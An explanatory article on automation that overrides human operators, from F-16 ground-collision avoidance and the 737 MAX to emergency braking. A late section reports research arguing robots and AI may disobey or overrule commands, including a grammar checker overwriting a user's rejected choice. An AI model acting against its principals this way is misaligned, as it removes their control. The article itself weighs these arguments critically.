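# Automation that overrides its operator: design, oversight and public acceptance

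## What it means for a machine to overrule its operator

Some automatic systems can block, change or replace a human operator's commands without being asked to at that moment. Most drivers have used antilock brakes, which briefly release a wheel while the driver is still pressing the pedal. Trains, airliners, nuclear reactors, hospital prescribing software and trading systems also have automatic overrides.

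Two cases from aviation show that automation that overrules a pilot can prevent a crash or cause one. In May 2016 a trainee fighter pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona, and by the time he regained consciousness his F-16 was already rolling itself upright and pulling away from the ground. In October 2018 and March 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off because software kept tilting the nose down in response to false readings from one faulty sensor, and the crews could not cope with it.

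The F-16 carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* quotes the test squadron commander as saying that the system had saved four pilots by that summer. The airliners carried the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), and their two crashes killed 346 people (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020). On the first of those flights, the pilots repeatedly trimmed the nose back up, and the trim system moved more than 30 times before the crash, according to early flight data reported by Fortune (2018).

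In both types of aircraft, software moved the flight controls without a command from the pilot. Over Arizona, it correctly responded to the danger of hitting the ground while the pilot was in no state to fly. On the airliners, it wrongly overrode pilots who were flying correctly, and the planes crashed. Anyone who builds such a system wants the rescue without the crashes, but both result from the software's ability to act without the pilot's command.

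### What counts, and what doesn't

A control-taking system is automation that can block, change or replace an operator's input without anyone asking it to at that moment. An intervention is a single occasion when it does so. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, gives the usual definition of automation as a device independently doing something "formerly carried out by a human". This definition is broad enough to include a dishwasher, but it omits the central issue here, that a human may be doing the job at the same time and want something else.

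Three related technologies are easy to confuse with control-taking systems. A warning, such as a cockpit voice calling "pull up", does not change the operator's input. An ordinary autopilot does move the controls, sometimes for hours, but the pilot switched it on and chose the settings it holds. A self-driving car that reaches its limits and prompts the driver to take the wheel is passing control in the opposite direction, from machine to human. The worry in that case is that the driver isn't ready, whereas a control-taking system often acts on someone who is alert and already doing something.

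A system can move from one category to another. An autopilot that keeps working against a pilot who is pulling hard on the control column is a control-taking system for as long as it does so. A vibrating accelerator pedal is a warning until it pushes back hard enough to lift the driver's foot.

A control-taking system can do four things to an input. In the table, *h* is the human's command and *m* is the machine's.

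| The system can | What reaches the machinery | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Block the input | Nothing | A microwave oven does not start while its door is open |
| Limit it | *h*, up to a ceiling | In a van with a speed governor, pressing the pedal harder does not take it past the set speed |
| Add to it | *h* + *m* | Lane-keeping assistance puts a small turning force on the steering wheel while the driver steers |
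| Replace it | *m* | Automatic emergency braking stops the car while the driver's foot is still on the accelerator |

Real products combine these forms of override. When a car skids, electronic stability control adds braking at individual wheels and limits engine power within the same half-second.

Adding is often the mildest of the four, but that depends on the machine's control authority, which is how much of the vehicle's movement it can command. MCAS only added to the pilots' inputs, and their control columns kept working throughout. But each MCAS command moved the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) by a fixed amount from its current position, and the FAA (2020) found that after several commands the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the column alone.

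Final authority, by contrast, is the right to prevail when human and machine give conflicting commands. A 737 crew had it in theory, because they could cut off the motor that drives the stabilizer. But an operator with final authority can still fail to prevail if the machine has enough control authority and the operator has too little time. The word "override" tends to blur these distinctions because people use it both when a machine overrules its operator and when an operator overrules the machine. Here, "operator override" always means the human overruling the machine's intervention.

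### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for dividing control between a human and a computer comes from research on remotely operated submersibles and their mechanical arms. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) defines ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then tells the human, at level 8 it tells the human only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides the human should know. At level 10 it acts and ignores the human.

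Systems that take control are at level 6 or above. Automatic emergency braking is roughly a 7, since the car brakes and a light or chime signals that it has done so. The scale is particularly useful for distinguishing whether the operator finds out about an intervention before it, after it or never.

The scale describes a computer that chooses and a human who consents, but it has no level for cases where the two push in opposite directions at the same time. It also doesn't record how hard the machine can push or for how long, so a system that takes complete control for one second a year could share a level with one that takes control permanently.

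Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens partly solved this problem in 2000 by splitting the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A collision warning is highly automated in gathering and analysis but hardly automated in action, while emergency braking is highly automated in all four. This description is better, and designers can see from it that the step from warning to taking control happens at the fourth function.

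Automation can also increase the operator's control in some respects, although a single ladder of automation levels implies that each step up reduces it. A driver who brakes hard without antilock brakes may lock the front wheels and lose the ability to steer. Antilock brakes take direct control of brake pressure away from the driver, who can still steer around the obstacle.

Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished shared control, in which human and machine work on the same task at the same time, from traded control, in which they work on it at different times. This distinction has lasted better than the ladder. Lane-keeping assistance is an example of shared control, since the driver feels the wheel pull and can give way or pull back. In emergency braking, control is traded, and the car operates the brakes instead of the driver for a second or two.

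When control is shared, the operator can feel through the hands what the machine is trying to do and resist it immediately, but the two keep pushing mildly against each other whenever their inputs conflict. Trading control avoids this but creates two awkward transitions, when the machine takes control and when it gives control back (the handback). In 1978 trading mostly meant that a human chose to hand a job over, whereas in a control-taking system the machine starts the trade.

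### Two ways to be wrong

Every system that can take control from its operator makes two kinds of error. An unneeded intervention, which aviation engineers call a nuisance activation, happens when no harm was coming. In a missed intervention, harm was coming and the machine did nothing. For a given set of sensors, the balance between the two depends on how much evidence the designer requires before the system acts. A system that acts on slight evidence misses little but interferes often, and requiring strong evidence makes interference rare but means the system sometimes acts too late.

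When real emergencies are rare, even an accurate system can intervene more often when it isn't needed than when it is. Suppose a car's braking software judges a million close approaches, of which 100 would end in a crash. It brakes in 99 of those 100 and in one in a thousand of the harmless ones. That produces 99 needed interventions and about 1,000 unneeded ones, so about ten out of every eleven times the car brakes, the driver sees no reason for it. If lowering the threshold for braking prevents the one remaining crash but doubles the rate of wrong braking, it also adds about 1,000 unneeded stops.

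In general, if *p* is the share of situations that are truly dangerous, *d* the share of those in which the machine acts, and *f* the share of harmless situations in which it acts anyway, then

unneeded share of all interventions = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

For even half the interventions to be needed, *f* has to fall to about *dp*. In the example, that means one wrong stop in ten thousand harmless approaches, so wrong stops would have to be about as rare as crashes.

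Better sensors and better prediction can reduce both errors together. Moving the trigger can't.

In their 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common reason people neglect a system or stop using it, which they called disuse. They traced the problem to designers who set the balance between false alarms and missed hazards without considering how rare the hazard is. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites a 1985 result by Sorkin and Woods that a human with an alarm may outperform a human alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low.

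These findings apply only partly to systems that take control. A false alarm takes up some of the operator's attention and reduces their trust, but they can ignore it. They can't ignore an unneeded intervention, which can do harm by itself, as a false alarm seldom does directly. If a car brakes hard on a motorway with nothing ahead of it, the driver behind may not stop in time. However, a system that takes control can work even if the operator doesn't believe it, as long as they don't switch it off.

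### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why relying on a competent human to step in when the machine is wrong works less well than designers expect. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about chemical and power plants.

A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which tends to be the hard and strange cases, and no longer does the routine work that kept the necessary skills in practice. Manual skill fades without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to do and when. So does knowledge of how the process behaves, because people build that up by acting and seeing the result. When the automation fails, an operator who is out of practice has to take over a process that has already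 gone wrong and needs more skill than usual.

Having an operator watch the machine is an unreliable safeguard. Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. There is also a logical problem with asking an operator to check the work of a computer that was installed because it does the job better. Operators can resent the arrangement, too. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

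Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), counted 1,800 scholarly works citing the original paper by late 2016 and argued that later accidents had supported it. Accidents are suggestive evidence, but they can't show how much skill an operator lost. A clean test would require some operators to give up their automation for months or years while others kept it, and few employers would agree to that.

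Bainbridge describes automation that does the routine work and leaves emergencies to the human. A control-taking system reverses this division, so the everyday skills of drivers and pilots should hold up fairly well. But they lose practice in extreme situations, such as braking on ice or recovering from a stall. They also face a new kind of emergency, the machine's own mistake, and must recognise it within seconds in a system that has almost always been right or has never acted in their presence. The 737 MAX crews faced this kind of emergency. The FAA afterwards required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure following any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system.

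Bainbridge accepted that people should not always keep control. Some failures, for example in a pressurized-water reactor, develop within a few seconds and without warning. Bainbridge wrote that these require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### From train stops to speed assistance

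Machines were overruling their operators long before computers. New York's first subway line opened in 1904 with trackside arms that rose at a red signal and tripped the brakes of any train that ran past it, whether or not the motorman wanted to stop. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, had an automatic safety rod that dropped into the core when radiation passed a set level. On 2 December 1942, the day the reactor first ran, the rod dropped unnecessarily because someone had set the level too low.

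Stopping a train or a reactor is usually the safe thing to do, and Bainbridge advised shutting such processes down automatically whenever shutdown is simple and inexpensive. Later machines lack this advantage. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying, so a machine that overrules the pilot also has to fly it well.

Antilock brakes were an early example of automation that corrects the operator while the vehicle is moving, which they do many times a second. They appeared on aircraft in the 1950s, and in 1978 Mercedes-Benz began selling cars with an electronic version made by Bosch. In 1988 the Airbus A320 entered airline service with fly-by-wire controls, in which the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers. In normal operation, those computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft or banking it too steeply. In 2003 Honda began selling a car in Japan that could brake by itself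 before a collision.

Thuloweit reports that the US Air Force began installing Auto GCAS across its F-16 fleet in 2013, after nearly three decades of development. The US Navy plans to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week, and the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported on 2 December 2026 that Israel's F-16s will get it soon.

The European Union has required automatic emergency braking and intelligent speed assistance in new cars since July 2024. Intelligent speed assistance warns the driver or reduces power at the speed limit, but the driver can override it.

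The trigger also changed over that century. A train stop responds to a red signal, while Auto GCAS and emergency braking respond to a forecast that the aircraft will hit the ground or the car will hit another. Forecasting can save people whom a simple switch could not, but it can also go wrong in many more ways.

The designer of such a system first has to decide whether the machine should ever have final authority. The next decisions are when the machine acts and whether it gives a warning, adds resistance in the controls, or imposes a soft limit, which the operator can pass with deliberate extra effort, or a hard limit, which the operator can't pass. The designer then has to work out how small the correction can be, how people can survive it when it is wrong, and how the operator can overrule it and regain control. A regulator has to approve the system and monitor it in service, and operators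 and the public have to tolerate it. Speed limiting in cars and ignition interlocks, which keep a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, have tested public patience more than most such technologies.

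## Deciding whether the machine should have final authority

### The case for the human

In US aviation, the pilot in command is responsible for the safety of the flight, and the regulations give that pilot almost unlimited authority to protect it. Billings (1991) made this the starting point for an approach to cockpit design in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. Several of his examples come from incident reports. According to Dekker, in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Billings was one of the main people behind the confidential US system for reporting aviation incidents.

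Billings reasoned that whoever is responsible for the outcome has to be in command. To be in command, pilots must take an active part in the flight, and they need information to do so. They must also be able to monitor the automation, which is possible only if it behaves predictably. The automation should also monitor the pilots for mistakes. Pilots need to know what the automation is set to do, and the automation needs information about what the pilots intend.

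Billings counted human error as a contributing factor in about two-thirds of airline accidents, but he still wanted pilots in command because designers can't foresee everything. In 1989, for example, an engine on a DC-10 broke apart in flight and the crew lost their normal flight controls. They steered to Sioux City, Iowa, by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and more than half of the people on board survived. In *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) similarly argue that reactor control rooms need people to deal with events that nobody planned for, including failures of the automation.

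Billings called automation "insubordinate" if it could make a bad situation worse. Some engine controllers of the time cut an engine to idle if it ran too fast, whether or not the other engines were working, and crews could not disable this. An older device turned a failed engine's propeller edge-on to the wind to reduce drag. It helped when it worked, but several aircraft crashed after it shut down a healthy engine.

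Airbus and Boeing took different views on hard limits, which pilots cannot override. Billings objected to them because they put designers rather than pilots in ultimate command. In one incident report, a crew abruptly banked a modern wide-body airliner to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. In several other cases, pilots exceeded the aircraft's legal load limits, and nearly all of them landed, though with damaged aircraft. But pilots can also misuse unlimited authority. Billings described two cases in which pilots shut off the fuel to both engines of an airliner soon after take-off, thinking they were operating the electronic engine controls. He admitted that such emergencies are too rare to provide much evidence for either philosophy.

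His position was less absolute than the slogan that the human must have final authority. He accepted limits on pilots for "truly compelling reasons", and he thought designers had to automate tasks that people could not do in time.

### The case for the machine

A driver can fail to notice a hazard, misread it, or understand it but have too little time to act. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, asked whether a machine that detects such a failure should do nothing. They compared warnings with interventions when a driver isn't braking as the car ahead slows sharply, and when a driver is about to move into the path of a faster car.

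In the braking case the computer judges the traffic first. Only if it finds danger does it check whether the driver is braking. Let *d* be the chance that it recognises a real danger, *n* the chance that it correctly notices that the driver is not braking, and *r* the chance that the driver responds to a warning in time. Then, for a driver who is failing to brake in real danger,

chance that a warning prevents the crash = *d* × *n* × *r*

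chance that automatic braking prevents the crash = *d* × *n*

With invented values of 0.95 for *d*, 0.99 for *n* and 0.7 for *r*, the warning prevents 66% of these crashes and automatic braking prevents 94%.

The computer can also detect danger where there is none. If the chance of that is *f*, a driver who is rightly not braking gets an unneeded warning or stop, depending on the design, with probability *f* × *n*. The two designs make this mistake equally often, but an unneeded stop can do more harm.

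For the lane change, the computer starts with the driver. It tries to detect the intention to change lanes, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the other lane is clear. Inagaki and Sheridan considered three responses:

- a warning
- a soft limit, which makes the steering wheel stiffer
- a hard limit, which ignores the driver's steering for a while

If *a* is the chance that the computer detects the intention, a hard limit prevents the collision with probability *a* × *d*. For the warning and the soft limit, the probability is *a* × *d* multiplied by the chance that the driver gives up the manoeuvre.

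If the computer wrongly judges the other lane to be unsafe, a hard limit prevents a safe lane change, while a soft limit lets the driver override it by turning the wheel harder. If the computer wrongly predicts that the driver is about to change lanes, a warning is annoying, but the driver may not notice a silent limit because they aren't turning the wheel.

The finding that intervention prevents more accidents than a warning follows almost directly from how it was calculated. The calculation for a warning includes the probability that the driver responds, which can't be greater than one, and the calculation for intervention leaves it out. Inagaki and Sheridan also assumed that the brakes or the steering limit work whenever the computer triggers them, and that the computer's errors in judging the traffic are independent of its errors in judging the driver. They discussed the harm from wrong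 interventions but didn't quantify it. That harm can be worse than a missed chance to change lanes, since a driver who tries to swerve around a fallen ladder could hit it if the wheel doesn't respond.

Inagaki and Sheridan also described driving simulator experiments in which the computer never made a mistake. Warnings did not prevent enough accidents, because drivers sometimes disregarded them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept the hard limit on lane changes, although it prevented more accidents than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggested that people may tolerate a machine that acts when they have failed to, but not one that stops them from doing what they want. They proposed letting the driver take back control, as a soft limit does.

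Blame is hard to assign whether the human or the machine has final authority. Billings argued that pilots need authority because they are responsible. Inagaki and Sheridan replied, in effect, that it may be unwise to hold people responsible just because they had authority, if they had no time to use it. But giving the machine authority doesn't necessarily relieve the human of blame. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which they quote, requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Under that wording, a driver could be held responsible for a stop the car made by itself. Whoever gives a machine final authority should therefore decide beforehand who is responsible for its mistakes.

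### An engine alert during take-off

Final authority doesn't have to stay with either the operator or the machine. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, summarised a mathematical analysis of what should happen when an engine alert sounds during an airliner's takeoff run. Under the standard rule, the crew should stop if the aircraft is below a speed known as V1 and continue if it is above that speed, because it may no longer have enough runway to stop.

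In this analysis the alert may be false, and the pilot may believe it, disbelieve it or hesitate. Inagaki considered two policies for a pilot who hesitates, trusting the alert and distrusting it. A wrong decision can lead to an emergency landing after taking off with a failed engine, an unnecessary stop, or running off the end of the runway. Inagaki compared the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when an automated system decides.

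| When the alert sounds | Who can start stopping before V1 | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot or automation | Pilot |
| Shortly before V1 | Automation, or a pilot who does not hesitate | Depends on the costs and error rates |
| Almost at V1 | Automation only | Depends on the costs and error rates |
| Even closer to V1 | Neither | Automation |

Early in the takeoff run, a pilot has time to recognise a false alert and avoid stopping unnecessarily. At the end of the run, the right action is to continue whether or not the engine has failed, because a pilot who tries to stop may run off the runway. In every row of the table, a pilot who hesitates does at least as well by distrusting the alert as by trusting it.

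Billings would probably have tried to improve the pilot's information first. Inagaki's analysis partly supports this, because a pilot whose display simply shows "Go" or "Abort" does as well as the automation, even in the last row of the table. But although the display helped pilots decide correctly, it did not guarantee that they would act in time. In a flight simulator, some pilots with this display still overran the runway when they had full authority, while none did when the computer could take over and continue the take-off.

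### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

A designer can turn this argument into a simple threshold. Let *p* be the probability that harm is coming, *h* the chance that the human recovers unaided, *M* the cost of the harm and *F* the cost of an unneeded intervention. Suppose for now that an intervention always works. If the machine does nothing, the expected cost is *p*(1 − *h*)*M*, because harm has to be coming and the human has to fail to avoid it. If the machine acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. It should act when doing nothing would cost more:

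*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / [(1 − *h*)*M*]

The left side is the odds of harm. For example, *M* might be 1,000 and *h* 0.9, meaning the operator avoids nine out of ten accidents without help. If the loss from an unneeded intervention is 1, the machine should act once the probability of harm passes about 1%. If the loss is 100, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is 100 but the operator is unconscious, *h* is zero and the threshold falls to about 9%.

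Real interventions don't always work. If *e* is the chance that one succeeds, and the human can no longer prevent the harm once the machine has acted, then (1 − *h*) becomes (*e* − *h*). With *e* = 0.95, the 50% threshold rises to 67%. If the machine is no more likely than the human to prevent the harm, it shouldn't act, however certain the danger.

An unneeded intervention can also be as bad as the accident it is meant to prevent. If *F* is also 1,000, the threshold is about 91% even when the intervention always works. The 737 MAX had this problem, and a single faulty sensor also gave its software false evidence of danger. No threshold helps much if the estimate of *p* is badly wrong, and a good estimate also has to reflect how rare real danger is.

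The rule treats each occasion separately, so it leaves out the possibility that a driver who has put up with several unneeded stops may switch the system off and lose its protection. It also doesn't account for the option of waiting half a second for better evidence, or for who would be harmed by each kind of mistake. When a car brakes for no reason, much of the risk falls on the people in the car behind.

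Someone also has to choose *M* and *F*. A manufacturer that worries more about lawsuits over unneeded braking than about crashes it failed to prevent will set *F* high, and its cars will seldom intervene, though a pedestrian would prefer a different figure. Billings's complaint about designers is most convincing here, because a machine with final authority enforces a judgement that people made months or years earlier, away from the situation. At the very least, designers should write down the values they assumed for *M* and *F* so that regulators and operators can dispute them.

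The value of *h* can also change. Inagaki described an experiment in which 20 students drove with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead but can brake only gently. In the first three trials, they had to notice for themselves when the car ahead was braking too hard for the system. In the next seven, an alert sounded when this happened. On the eleventh trial, the alert failed to sound, and the students reacted significantly late.

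That experiment shows short-term reliance rather than a lasting loss of skill, but either would lower *h*. If *h* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the 50% threshold drops to about 17%. Operators' growing dependence on a system can therefore look like a reason to give it more authority. Designers should measure how well people recover without the system, both before they start using it and after months of use.

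### When a warning is enough

A warning works by raising *h*, so the designer can apply the same rule to a warned operator. With *M* = 1,000 and *F* = 100, a warning that raises *h* from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the threshold for taking control from 50% to about 91%, so the machine can leave all but the most certain cases to the operator.

For this to work, the operator needs enough time to notice the warning, understand it and act, and the vehicle needs enough time to respond. Inagaki compared the time available in different vehicles. An airliner's Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft. Between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest approach, it instructs the crew to climb or descend, and pilots should respond within 5 seconds. An airliner's ground-proximity system gives its most urgent warning 20 to 30 seconds ahead. A car's collision warning may come only a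 few seconds before impact, and the driver may have had no training in how to respond.

The operator must also be able to respond. A warning doesn't help a pilot who has blacked out, however early it comes. Auto GCAS warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot doesn't, so it covers both pilots who can respond and those who can't. Even an alert driver may hesitate. Inagaki gives the example of someone driving fast at night who is warned of an obstacle ahead, sees nothing and wonders whether the alarm is false.

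Inagaki also reported a computer simulation that tested three cruise control designs when the car ahead brakes hard. One only warned the driver, another warned the driver and then braked if the driver did not react, and the third warned and braked at the same time. The warning-only design led to significantly more accidents than either of the others. The researchers had programmed the simulated drivers to become less vigilant, so the results show what happens if drivers become complacent, but not how often they do.

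A warning can fail even when a capable crew has time to act on it. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed them to climb, while the Boeing's TCAS instructed its crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

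Inagaki used the collision to show that even professionals may not respond appropriately, and noted that TCAS had no authority to make pilots obey it. If both aircraft had carried out their TCAS instructions automatically, one would have climbed and the other descended. But the accident also fits Billings's principle that each part of a system must know what the others intend, since the controller did not know what TCAS had instructed the crews to do. A clear rule that TCAS instructions outrank the controller's could also have prevented the collision, so the accident doesn't show that TCAS needed control of the aircraft. International aviation authorities later made that rule explicit.

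### Should a robot obey?

Robotics researchers have asked the same question in a more general form. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, modelled a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot has to estimate what they want from the orders so far, and at each step it can obey or do something else. The benefit of that freedom is

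Δ = E[*R*(robot's action) − *R*(human's order)]

where *R* is the value of an action to the person and E means the average over everything the robot is unsure about. A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero.

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that makes the best use of its evidence never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. Obeying is always one of the robot's options, so it disobeys only when it expects the person to be better off as a result. The two robots behave identically only if the person never gives a wrong order. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying. But mistaken orders are poor evidence of what the person wants, so the robot learns more slowly from the people it could help most.

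The proof depends on the robot having a correct model of what people might want. If that model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. If it includes irrelevant things, the robot becomes more obedient and still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore favoured models that include too much over models that include too little. A robot using one standard method of estimation should obey nearly every first order it receives, so they proposed that a robot that rejects first orders should fall back on obedience, because its model is probably missing something. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

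This helps explain why some systems that take control are easier to justify than others. Auto GCAS can work with a very crude model of what a pilot wants because almost no pilot wants to hit the ground. Drivers have many reasons to go fast or change lanes, and a car that measures only speed and distance can't distinguish a careless driver from one rushing a passenger to hospital.

A guide dog will disobey a blind handler's command to go forward if a car is coming. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) takes this as a model for machines and describes five steps that Mirsky and the computer scientist Peter Stone had proposed earlier. The machine keeps a standing goal, such as the handler's safety, and works out the handler's current goal and their plan for reaching it. It then checks that plan against both goals. If there is a conflict, it can ask a question, suggest an alternative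 or, if necessary, overrule the command. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds.

The dog's refusal is easy to defend because standing still on the pavement does little harm, so *F* is low. The five steps are most useful when there is time to talk, whereas a car one second from a collision can only brake or not brake. In one of Mirsky's examples, a guide robot could safely take the next turn but recognises that the route leads to a crossing its handler can't manage, so it suggests another route early.

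Mirsky proposes starting with settings where human and machine have exactly the same aims, and clearly defining where the machine may act alone. Human designers would keep control of the thresholds for this. Mirsky also warns that people could get around a machine's safeguards by exploiting its ability to disobey, and that disobedience may damage trust if it seems wrong to the operator, even when it turns out well.

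One of Mirsky's less convincing examples is a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has seen the suggestion and rejected it. Odd wording in a contract may be deliberate, and the software has plenty of time to ask again, so it should leave the text alone.

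## Setting the moment of intervention

A machine allowed to override its operator still needs a rule for when to do so. The engineers behind the F-16's Auto GCAS chose to have it intervene about as late as the aircraft's performance allows, and they determined that moment through test flights in which pilots flew toward the ground.

### Why preventing the crash comes last

In order of priority, Auto GCAS must do no harm, avoid impeding the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions, according to *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a briefing by Skoog, NASA's manager of that project.

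Doing no harm means that the software moves the controls only when it is reasonably certain that this won't make things worse. In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) specify that the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the airframe or send the aircraft out of control, and that the pilot must be able to intervene. Doing no harm can also mean not acting at all. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, by the FAA VAIL Project, a team building open-source versions, gives the example of a system that disables itself when it can't verify its orientation sensors' readings. A pull-up based on wrong orientation data could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground.

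Not interfering with pilots takes priority over preventing crashes because fighter pilots dive at the ground and fly low as part of their job, and they can switch the system off. Suppose one version would prevent 98% of ground collisions when it is on, but interferes so often that pilots leave it off half the time. It would prevent 49% of collisions overall, fewer than a version that would prevent only 90% but that pilots always leave on.

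In practice the ranking settles doubtful cases, although taken literally it would favour a system that never acted, since that could do no harm and never get in the way. If the software can't establish that a collision is coming, or that its own manoeuvre would help, it leaves the aircraft alone, and some crashes will happen as a result. The designers still aimed to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions in the historical record, according to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015).

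### How the software finds the last moment

Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the automatic recovery started now. As long as that escape path clears the terrain, the system can still wait. The simplest way to predict a collision, by contrast, is to project the aircraft's current path forward and see whether it meets the ground.

Skoog's briefing sets out the steps:

1. Sensors measure the aircraft's position and motion.
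2. The software predicts the escape path, which consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull-up and a climb. The prediction takes account of the aircraft's mass, its configuration and the available thrust.
3. The software scans a stored terrain map in the area the aircraft could reach. It sorts the points by distance and keeps only the highest in each distance band, which reduces a three-dimensional landscape to a side-on profile.
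4. It compares the escape path with that profile. If the path comes too close and the data pass an integrity check, the flight controls start the recovery.

The F-16 repeats this cycle about 12 times a second. Keeping only the highest point in each band is cautious, because the software treats a peak slightly to one side as if it lay straight ahead. With a stored map, the aircraft also doesn't have to scan the ground with radar, which could reveal its position to an enemy.

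A fighter has the thrust to climb over most obstacles, so a single recovery manoeuvre is enough and the software only has to determine when to start it.

### A dive at 200 metres per second

A simplified example shows how little time this leaves. An aircraft is diving at 30 degrees towards flat ground at 200 metres per second, with its wings already level. When it pulls up at a steady speed *v*, its path curves along part of a circle with radius *v*²/*a*, where *a* is the acceleration that bends the path. If *θ* is the dive angle, the height it loses before it levels out is

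height lost = (*v*² / *a*) × (1 − cos *θ*)

In a 5 g pull-up, the wings produce a force five times the aircraft's weight. About 1 g of that holds the aircraft up, and the remaining 4 g or so, or 39 metres per second squared, curves its path upward. The radius of the curve is about 1,020 metres, and the aircraft loses about 137 metres of height during the pull-up. It is descending at 100 metres per second when the pull-up starts, so the recovery has to begin about 1.4 seconds before the aircraft would otherwise have hit the ground.

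A real system has to start sooner. In the patent *Aircraft ground collision avoidance and autorecovery systems device*, the total height lost includes the height lost during the pull-up at constant g and while the aircraft builds up to that g, among other terms. If the build-up takes half a second, the example aircraft loses up to another 50 metres. An aircraft that begins in a steep bank, or upside down, also has to roll level.

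Speed matters even more, because the height lost grows with the square of the speed. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) reports that the Arizona trainee's recovery began at around 8,700 feet and 650 knots, or about 334 metres per second. Even in a 30-degree dive, an aircraft at that speed would lose about 380 metres during the pull-up.

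Waiting until the last moment also makes small disturbances dangerous. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, quotes Skoog as saying that a 0.3-second disturbance during a hard pull-up caused a loss of hundreds of feet of height in testing.

### The nuisance budget

The aircraft's performance determines the latest moment at which a recovery can work, but the developers had to measure in flight the earliest moment at which pilots would accept one. Lyons and colleagues describe how pilots flew toward terrain in different conditions and started a recovery when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

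The nuisance budget is the time between the moment when an alert pilot would no longer consider a recovery a nuisance and the last moment when a full-strength recovery would just clear the ground. Flight tests in 1997 put it at 1.5 seconds for the F-16. In the example dive, the automatic recovery should therefore start between 2.9 and 1.4 seconds before impact, when the aircraft is between 287 and 137 metres above the ground.

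In the later programme that Skoog managed, crews simulated every test run before flying it. They started with a safety margin of at least 4 seconds before the last possible recovery, then reduced it to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if they reached their comfort limit. Control room staff monitored altitude, dive angle, bank and airspeed and could call off the run. By then, researchers had spent 22 years developing the technology on an experimental F-16, with more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in flight and more than 40 evaluation pilots.

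Earlier attempts to define a nuisance had used height above the ground. Skoog preferred time because it accounts for speed, dive angle and the aircraft's performance, but the time has to be measured to the last possible recovery, not to impact. In a 60-degree dive at 200 metres per second, the pull-up takes about 510 metres of height and has to start 2.9 seconds before impact. A rule to act 2.9 seconds before impact would therefore intervene at the last possible moment in this dive, but at the earliest acceptable moment in the 30-degree dive.

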